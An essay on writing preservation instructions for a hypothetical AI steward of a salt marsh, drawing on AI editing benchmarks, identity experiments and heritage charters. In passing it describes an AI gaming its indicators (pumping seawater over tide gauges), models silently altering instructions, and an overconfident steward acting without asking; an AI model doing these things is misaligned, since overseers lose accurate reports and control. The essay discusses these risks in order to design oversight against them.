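Suppose each edit destroys 1.4% of what is left of a document. After twenty edits, about 75% remains (0.986²⁰), close to what the leading models kept in DELEGATE-52. A checker that compares each version with the one before and requires 95% similarity would approve every edit, because each new version is 98.6% similar to the last. It would also approve twenty edits that each destroyed 5%, although only 36% of the document would be left.

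To keep 95% of the document after twenty edits, the checker would have to require about 99.7% similarity at each edit. If the edits never end, any fixed loss allowed per edit can eventually add up to too much. Comparing each version with the original is safer, and in this example would reveal the problem at the fourth edit, when 94.5% is left.

In DELEGATE-52, though, most of the losses were sudden. The models got through some round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 points or more in a single one, and these drops accounted for about 80% of all the damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided them in 62% of its runs. A 95% test after each round trip would therefore have caught most of the damage, while an inspector who checked only a few round trips might easily have seen nothing wrong.

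That test works because a round trip should leave the document unchanged. Ordinary edits are supposed to change it, and splitting the accounts by type of expense changes it a great deal. A useful check would cover what the edit should leave alone, such as the number of payments and their total. *DocOps* (2026), another test of AI agents, found that agents often made edits that looked reasonable locally but lost track of the page order or damaged formulas elsewhere in the file.

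In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal. Because each generation compares stocks only with the recent past, the baseline gets worse every generation and nobody notices the whole loss.

Suppose a marsh has 1,000 pairs of breeding birds and loses a fifth of them every 25 years. After a century, 410 pairs are left. An ecologist who began work 25 years earlier remembers 512 pairs, so she sees a loss of 102. If those pairs came back, she might call the marsh fully recovered, though it would have just over half of its original birds.

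An AI steward could avoid this by keeping the first survey for as long as it operated. But if its designers retrained it every year on recent data, it could come to treat a poor marsh as normal, much as translation programs for small languages can learn to repeat earlier programs' mistakes. Even with the first survey, the steward would have to judge which differences were damage. A marsh may move inland, or a set of accounts may gain new payments, without being damaged.

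### What a snapshot can restore

The simplest way to protect a document is to save a copy before each edit. An exact copy of a text is the same text, so restoring it removes every later error. *ECHO* (2026) tested a slide-editing system that saves snapshots. After 445 editing operations on one file, the system restored the file exactly to its earlier state.

The copy has to be exact, and ordinary software doesn't always make it so. *EditPPT* (2026) reports that opening and saving a typical slide deck in Google Slides, without editing anything, changed about 19% of its shapes.

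Even a perfect snapshot covers only what the computer controls. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an AI agent return to an earlier point in its work. The system can restore files and running programs in the agent's own closed environment. It can't take a snapshot of an outside service, so it records actions that would undo what the agent did there, such as restoring old values in a database. This works only if such an action exists. Going back also discards any good work done since the snapshot, and somebody first has to notice the error and know which copy is sound.

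A marsh can't be restored from a saved copy the way a text can. A steward could scan every creek and list every plant, but a scan can't hold back water or feed a bird. If contractors used the scan to rebuild the marsh with new mud and plants, the result would be a replica. Even a machine that could put every surviving grain and plant back where it was forty years ago would erase the creeks that had formed since and remove the plants that had grown from seed. Unlike a text, which loses nothing by spending forty years on a disk, a marsh keeps changing, and those changes are part of what the steward was supposed to protect.

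Regular scans are still worth making because they can show when a creek closed and whether the tide or a digger closed it. The steward can then reopen the creek, which repairs the damage without undoing the marsh's other changes. This is more like the undo actions that Guo and colleagues use for outside services than like restoring a file.

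## Writing the instruction: whose judgement, which criteria and what to do in doubt

Before a steward reopens a creek, somebody has to decide that its closing was damage and not one of the marsh's ordinary changes. An authority could write a rule for creeks, but it could never list everything that might happen to a marsh in forty years. When AI developers can't write down a rule, they usually collect people's judgements of many examples and train a model to predict how people would judge new ones. Here, they could describe thousands of things before and after a change, ask people whether each was still the same thing, and train the steward on the answers.

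### What people count as the same thing

Researchers have already asked people questions like this, which gives some idea of what the steward would learn. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues told 2,722 people in 22 countries about John, who built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago. He has since replaced every plank, and last month he used the old ones to build a second boat to the same plans. Two friends want to borrow Drifter and disagree about which boat it is. Participants had to side with one of them and say how certain they were.

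Of the 2,426 people who understood the story, 64% chose the repaired boat. The share was 82% in Italy, and people in Mongolia split evenly. Among 56 Nasa, an Indigenous people of Colombia, 71% chose the boat made of the old planks. The researchers used a different scale for certainty in Colombia. Elsewhere, people on both sides were about 79% certain on average.

A model that learnt to give the most common answer would identify the repaired boat as Drifter, and most of the Nasa participants would disagree. Their answers would hardly affect the training, since leaving them out would change the overall figure by less than one percentage point. Hiring more careful raters wouldn't produce agreement. Among people who got nothing right on a short reasoning test, 76% chose the repaired boat, compared with 58% of those with a perfect score.

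*How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020) objects that these results are no evidence about whether the story is a genuine puzzle, because people who disagree with one another may each find the answer obvious. Later experiments with British and American readers added the option that both boats had some claim to be Drifter. It was the most popular answer every time, chosen by 44% to 71% of readers. When those readers then had to pick one boat, the friends' plans seemed to matter. About two thirds picked the repaired boat if the friends wanted it for an outing, but only half did if it was for a museum exhibition. Someone who trained a steward on forced choices, without recording what the boat was for, would lose that information.

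In other experiments, the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children a machine that seemed to duplicate objects but was really a conjurer's cabinet with an assistant behind it. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008) reports that children were less willing to accept a copy of a toy they were attached to than a copy of another favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the toy they slept with, and most of the others wanted the original back. Six-year-olds thought the copy of a silver goblet was worth as much as the original, unless they had heard that the original once belonged to the Queen.

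Adults make similar distinctions. *Art and authenticity* (2012), by Bloom and the psychologist George Newman, describes five experiments in which people imagined duplicates of paintings, furniture and other things. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, Bloom and Newman think people value an original artwork partly as a creative performance and partly because the artist touched it, and even a perfect copy lacks both. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a small experiment by Newman and others in which 37 students read about a young man who made either an artwork or a tool. Someone then made an exact duplicate and destroyed the original. The students were less likely to see the duplicate as continuing the original if it was an artwork than if it was a tool, but more likely to if the artist had made the duplicate himself.

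How much more people value an original than a copy also depends on where they live. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (2014), Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues asked 241 American and Indian adults to imagine a perfect copying machine. Each person rated one object and its copy on price, how much they would like to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

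| Object | Original, US | Copy, US | Original, India | Copy, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater that belonged to John F. Kennedy | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Americans valued the original sweater and painting over their copies by a much wider margin than Indians did, but the two groups hardly differed about the moon rock, and any difference over the bone could have been due to chance. Indian participants may have cared less about an American president, so Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 609 people and a sweater that had belonged to each person's favourite living celebrity. The gap between the countries remained. A steward that learnt mainly from Americans might therefore protect a leader's relics more strictly than an Indian village would want, even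 if it judged fossils much as the villagers did.

### Better, worse and the same

People's judgements of identity also depend on whether they like the result. In *The good ship Theseus* (De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, 2014), participants read a story about a band, a scientific paper, a country, a university or a conference. In the university story, some departments taught imaginatively and others read aloud from textbooks. Over the years, the university closed some departments and opened new ones, until most taught well in one version and badly in the other. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the new university was "not really the same".

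Across the five stories, the average was 5.33 when the thing had got worse and 4.35 when it had improved. Perhaps participants had assumed that the founders intended the good features, or that there had been more good features to begin with. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which people intended the good and bad features alike, and each thing changed from mostly good to mostly bad or the reverse. The average was 5.67 when the thing got worse and 4.99 when it improved. Both are above the midpoint of 4, so on average, people still leaned towards saying that an improved thing was no longer the same, though less strongly than when it had got worse.

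In a separate study, liberals were more likely to say that a thing had lost its identity if it changed in a conservative direction, and conservatives if it changed in a liberal one. For instance, a conference might come to deal almost only with climate change, or almost only with military technology. If an AI steward of a court learnt from raters who mostly belonged to one party, it would be too ready to accept reforms that party favoured. Albert's account of the two Thirteenth Amendments helps correct this bias, because he treats the abolition of slavery as both a change in the constitution's identity and a great improvement.

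Participants tended to regard a thing's good features as part of its essence, which is quite reasonable for a university, since a place where nobody teaches or studies properly has lost what universities are for. But the reasoning works badly for the restocked marsh. If raters saw photographs of a thin, sickly marsh and then of a lush one full of foreign plants, many would probably be more willing to call it the same marsh than if they saw the photographs in the opposite order, even though the lush marsh had lost every native species.

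A steward that learnt from all these experiments would pick up some sensible distinctions, such as the one between a tool and a child's favourite toy. It would also pick up the influence of the raters' politics and nationality, and it might lose sight of how much people differ. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) found that no model it tested came close to matching the variety in how people understand concepts. Models trained further on human or AI feedback generally showed less variety than those without such training. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) had models play the part of physicists and philosophers, and the models' views were similar to real people's on average but more coherent. Both papers tested fairly old models, but an authority that wanted to know whether villagers would disagree about a marsh should still be wary of asking a model to play the villagers.

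### The objection that a good model already understands

A capable language model, though, has already read charters, repair manuals and complaints about bad restorations. If someone tells it to "protect the cathedral", it will know that they don't want it to scan the building and sell the stone. It can also work out things that no one would think to write down. If a rare bat moved into the tower a week before the roofers arrived, a sensible model would contact bat experts, even if its instructions covered only masonry. On this view, long specifications made sense for agents that lacked this background knowledge, but now they are mostly a hindrance.

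The objection is right about a great many cases and is a good reason to keep an instruction readable. Models have sometimes missed distinctions that people find obvious. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four models matched human moral judgements on 30 known scenarios, but their ratings hardly changed when the researchers altered a word or two. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. But the four included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which are long out of date, and current models may well notice the difference.

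People who perfectly understand an instruction to preserve something still disagree about what it requires. Villeneuve hid the joins in the vault of Notre-Dame, while the Venice Charter calls for such joins to be visible. In mid-Wales, some people would protect an upland by keeping the sheep and others by removing them. Biologists who know all about the ghost wolves of the Gulf Coast can disagree about whether breeding them with red wolves would save the red wolf or dilute it. A model that understood what everyone involved meant would still have to choose between them, and it might do so without anyone noticing.

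Models do choose when asked. In *If you replace every plank on a ship over time*, an informal poll by the AI company Opper, all six models said that a ship with every plank replaced would still be the same ship. In another Opper poll, four out of five did. Eleven votes are weak evidence, and the question left out the second ship, rebuilt from the discarded planks, so these results aren't comparable to the 64% in the rowboat study. One answer did bring up the second ship and called it "a replica or museum exhibit". Most of the Nasa participants would have called such a boat Drifter. A person who is too sure about this may harm one boat, but a single model might look after thousands of sites and apply the same opinion to all of them.

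Researchers have recently tested what models think about their own identity. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) separates what a model takes itself to be from the changes it thinks it would survive. A model might identify itself with its weights, the numbers that training produces, or with its goal, and the researchers test whether it would be satisfied if a copy of that thing continued elsewhere. In *Models differ in identity propensities*, 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how they would feel about switching to each of seven descriptions of themselves. A model that thinks a copy of itself is good enough might also think a copy of a marsh is good enough, but this is a guess until someone asks the same models both kinds of question.

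A model may also understand an order but not follow it. AlShikh found that models silently altered clear business instructions. It is sensible for the authority to write down how to resolve the disagreements it can foresee, leave ordinary judgement to the model, and require the model to ask about the rest.

### How conservators write it down

Heritage managers and restoration ecologists have written such instructions for decades. When the World Heritage Committee lists a site, it adopts a statement of outstanding universal value. The statement describes the site, the listing criteria it meets, how complete it is and how the country will protect it. For cultural sites, it also covers authenticity. Managers then identify the site's attributes, the features that carry its value. These may be physical, like a town wall, or practices, like a way of farming terraces.

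The attributes make the statement usable. If a city wants to build a tower near a listed palace, assessors can check how the tower would affect each attribute. The tower might leave the palace itself untouched but ruin the view from the river, which will count against it only if the view is one of the attributes. Because the statement is written before the tower is proposed, the developer can't choose the values afterwards. But the statement records why a site matters to the whole world, and the people who live there may care about something else, such as the market in the palace square.

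Australian conservators use a broader document, the Burra Charter, which the Australian branch of ICOMOS first adopted in the town of Burra in 1979 and last revised in 2013. Managers must first establish a place's cultural significance, then write a policy for looking after it, and only then start managing it. Significance covers aesthetic, historic, scientific, social and spiritual value to past, present and future generations. Like the Nara document, the charter has no fixed method for scoring these values, and it allows for a place meaning different things to different groups.

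The charter has more guidance on change. Managers should change "as much as necessary but as little as possible", and if they must reduce a place's significance, the change should be reversible. They have to judge each proposal against the statement of significance, involve the people to whom the place matters, and record who is responsible for each decision. An AI steward could follow most of this as it stands. But if two groups' values conflict, the charter's main guidance is to respect both, which is hard if one group wants the old chapel roof thatched and the other wants it tiled.

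The Society for Ecological Restoration, an international body of scientists and practitioners, publishes standards that are closer to what a marsh needs. Under the 2019 edition, restorers build a reference model of the condition the site would be in if nobody had degraded it, allowing for environmental change such as a warming climate. They draw on several similar sites and historical records, because any single site has its own peculiarities. The model covers six things: threats, physical conditions, species, structure, functions such as nutrient cycling, and exchanges with the surrounding land and water. Restorers can rate a site's recovery on each from one to five stars.

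Unlike the AI researchers' inaction baseline, a reference model gives the steward a reason to object to the farmer's embankment. In the model, the tide still reaches the pasture, so the embankment can count as degradation. Somebody still has to decide which human influences are degradation and which belong to the place, and the Welsh sheep show that this is partly a value judgement.

All these documents are written for professionals, who have colleagues to ask and a reputation to lose. An AI steward working alone overnight needs to be told which criterion comes first and what it may do before anyone answers.

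### A specification for the salt marsh

Suppose the coastal authority consults the nearby village, the farmers and an ecologist, then replaces "protect this salt marsh" with the following instruction.

| Field | What the authority writes |
|---|---|
| Object | The marsh on the attached survey, and any marsh that spreads from it naturally |
| Kind | A tidal system. It is neither a fixed strip of land nor a list of plants |
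| Criteria, in order of priority | 1. The sea floods and drains it. 2. It has grown from the earlier marsh without a break. 3. Its native species breed there. 4. The village can hold its festival on the shore. 5. It shelters fish and stores floodwater |
| Change allowed without asking | Creeks may shift and the edge may move inland. Species may rise and fall within the range at four reference marshes. The steward may remove litter and clear blocked creeks |
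| Substitutes that don't count | A marsh built elsewhere, stored seeds, a digital scan, or plants kept alive behind a barrier |
| Indicators and records | Tide readings at twelve points, yearly counts of plants and breeding birds, and the origin of everything planted. The steward compares each survey with the first one. The university keeps its own copy of the log and checks three tide gauges by hand |
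| Who decides | An independent ecologist on questions of fact, a local panel on disputed meanings, and a court on appeal |
| Conflict and doubt | A serious threat to a higher criterion outweighs a lower one. If criteria conflict in a way the order doesn't cover, the steward takes the most easily reversed action and asks the panel |

The word "serious" in the last row is important because, under a strict ranking, the slightest loss on the first criterion would outweigh any loss on the others. The steward couldn't close a flood gate for one night even if a storm surge was about to wash the festival ground away. The authority might define a serious threat as one that would keep the tide off a tenth of the marsh for more than a month. These figures are arbitrary, like the thresholds for reed cover, but everyone can see and dispute them.

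The order of the criteria is also a choice. An authority that only wanted to satisfy a regulation about hectares would put the fifth criterion first and delete the second, so that it could accept a marsh built elsewhere. This authority put the tide first because its ecologist thinks that a marsh without a tide soon stops being a marsh. It put descent above the native species because it would rather keep the old marsh in poor condition than have a perfect new one. The villagers argued for ranking the festival higher and lost, but it is still on the list.

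The steward can now easily refuse the port company's offer. The new marsh twenty kilometres up the coast would have tides, plants and fish, but it wouldn't have grown from the old one, and the authority has listed such a marsh among the substitutes that don't count. If the company thinks the port is worth more than the marsh, it can ask the authority to withdraw the order. If the authority does, the public will know that it has given up the marsh rather than moved it.

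The wall fails on the first criterion. The steward's yearly counts would look excellent, since every plant would still be in place, but all twelve tide gauges would read zero. The steward couldn't fix this by pumping seawater over the gauges, because the order requires the sea to flood the marsh, and the university would notice that its hand measurements didn't match the gauges. A temporary barrier might still be justified, for example to keep out an oil spill. The steward could close it at once under the rule about doubt and would then have to tell the panel when it planned to reopen it.

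Replacing the species is harder, and the table alone doesn't settle it. Suppose the first survey found twenty plant species, warmer water is killing one of them, and the steward proposes replacing it with a hardier relative from further south. Because the order requires every survey to be compared with the first, a survey after a second replacement would show that the marsh had kept only eighteen of its original twenty species. The order also doesn't list planting among the changes allowed without asking, so the panel would hear about the first replacement before it happened.

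The panel could tell the steward to try southern plants of the same species first, which might save the species in the marsh but not the local population. If that failed, the panel could accept bare mud in a few places or approve the hardier relative. In either case, the steward would report that the marsh had lost a native species. After forty years, the marsh might be green and tidal but have only six of its original plant species, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the order had succeeded. But unlike the authority in the original story, they would know what had happened and who had agreed to each step.

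### Who should decide the hard cases

The ecologist, the panel and the court have separate jobs because they are good at different things. Ecologists can say whether the tide still reaches a creek and what will probably happen if a bank gives way, but they have no special knowledge of whether a festival matters more than a rare sedge. Experts also don't always agree, as the Venice and Nara meetings showed.

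An authority might want to save money by letting the steward act as the expert. The steward would then be judging its own work, and models may not be good enough judges. *CArtBench* (2026) asked models to pick the authentic work from each of ten pairs of Chinese artworks and imitations. The best model got six right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 38% of the time. Ten pairs are too few to rank the models, and later models may do better, but this result doesn't justify letting a steward certify that what it planted is the old marsh.

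Local people know how a place is used and have to live with the result. Another reason to let Indigenous communities decide is that outsiders have often taken such decisions away from them, sometimes in the name of conservation. New Zealand found one way to share authority when it made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one person to speak for it, and the government nominates another. An AI steward could report to a pair like that, although the arrangement has no rule for what should happen if they disagree.

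Communities can also choose to give up what outsiders want them to keep. In 2005, about two thirds of those who voted in a referendum in Dresden supported a new bridge over the Elbe. The World Heritage Committee thought the bridge would spoil the river landscape it had listed, and in 2009 it removed the site from its list. The committee judged how much damage the bridge did, while the voters decided that having a bridge was worth the damage. A steward's instructions should keep these two decisions separate. The local panel may be entitled to give up part of the marsh for a road, but it shouldn't also be able to declare the marsh unharmed.

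Courts are useful when someone thinks the panel has broken its own rules. Judges hear both sides and give reasons in public, and they can overrule the authority that pays for the steward. But they are slow, they usually act only if someone brings a case, and they are better at deciding whether the panel consulted the farmers than whether a marsh with six native plants is still the same marsh. If the authority leaves the definitions vague, judges will have to supply them, as India's did when the constitution did not specify any parts that parliament could not amend.

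Future people have as much at stake as anyone but can't be consulted. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations and can advise public bodies but not overrule them. But anyone can claim to know what future people will want. The port company could say they will need jobs, and the ecologist could say they will miss the birds. Albert's objection to unamendable clauses also applies to a rule that protects the marsh for ever. A modest way to respect future people is to leave them a choice. Keeping the marsh does that, since they could still fill it in later but couldn't get the old marsh back once it was gone.

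The panel should have the main say over what the marsh is for, and both the village and the farmers whose pasture the marsh will spread into should have seats on it. The panel should have to accept the ecologist's findings on matters of fact, and it should need a larger majority for anything that later people couldn't undo. Nobody who stands to profit from a change should be able to approve it alone, and the steward shouldn't rule on whether it has succeeded.

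### Asking, and the cost of waiting

For the same reason, a steward that isn't sure what an order means should prefer actions that people can reverse, and ask before it does anything they can't reverse. If it leaves a creek open and the panel would have preferred it closed, the panel can close it next week, but a later ruling is much less useful once the steward has filled the creek with concrete.

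This rule is less simple than it sounds, because doing nothing can also be irreversible. If the steward waits because it is unsure about an embankment, the farmer can still build it. Some actions also look reversible but aren't. The steward could dig up a foreign grass it had planted, but not once the seeds had spread along the coast. And if it sent the panel fifty questions a day, the members would soon approve them without reading, so it should ask only when the answer would change what it does.

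How long the AI can wait depends on how fast the loss is. Suppose the marsh surface is 120 millimetres above the level at which the plants would drown. The sea rises by 7 millimetres a year and new mud raises the marsh by 3, so the margin shrinks by 4 millimetres a year and will last for thirty years. If the panel takes two years to decide whether the marsh should move inland, the margin shrinks by 8 millimetres, which is a small loss in return for a decision the farmers might accept.

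Suppose instead that a disease is killing half a hectare of marsh grass a week. The steward could stop it by clearing a strip of ten healthy hectares, which would take decades to recover. It puts the chance that the panel would refuse at one in five, perhaps because some of the grass might prove resistant. If it clears the strip without asking, the expected loss from unwanted clearing is a fifth of ten hectares, or 2 hectares. If it asks and the answer takes two weeks, the disease kills another hectare. The delay matters only if the panel then agrees to the clearing, so the expected loss from asking is 0.8 hectares, and the steward should ask. If the answer takes twelve weeks, that loss rises to 4.8 hectares, and clearing the strip at once has the lower expected loss.

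The authority shouldn't let the steward act on that calculation, because the one-in-five chance of refusal is the steward's own estimate. An overconfident steward might put the chance at one in fifty. The expected loss from acting alone would then be only 0.2 hectares, and the steward would hardly ever ask. The authority would do better to appoint someone who can rule on emergencies within two days. While waiting for a ruling, the steward could collect seed and keep boats and walkers away from the infected grass, steps that nobody is likely to regret.

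The authority could let the steward clear up to one hectare if the person on duty doesn't answer. That limit would keep the steward from clearing ten healthy hectares because of a wrong diagnosis, but the authority might lose the marsh if clearing one hectare only slowed a disease that a larger clearing might have stopped. The authority has to decide in advance which risk it would rather take, because there will be no time to discuss it once the grass is dying.
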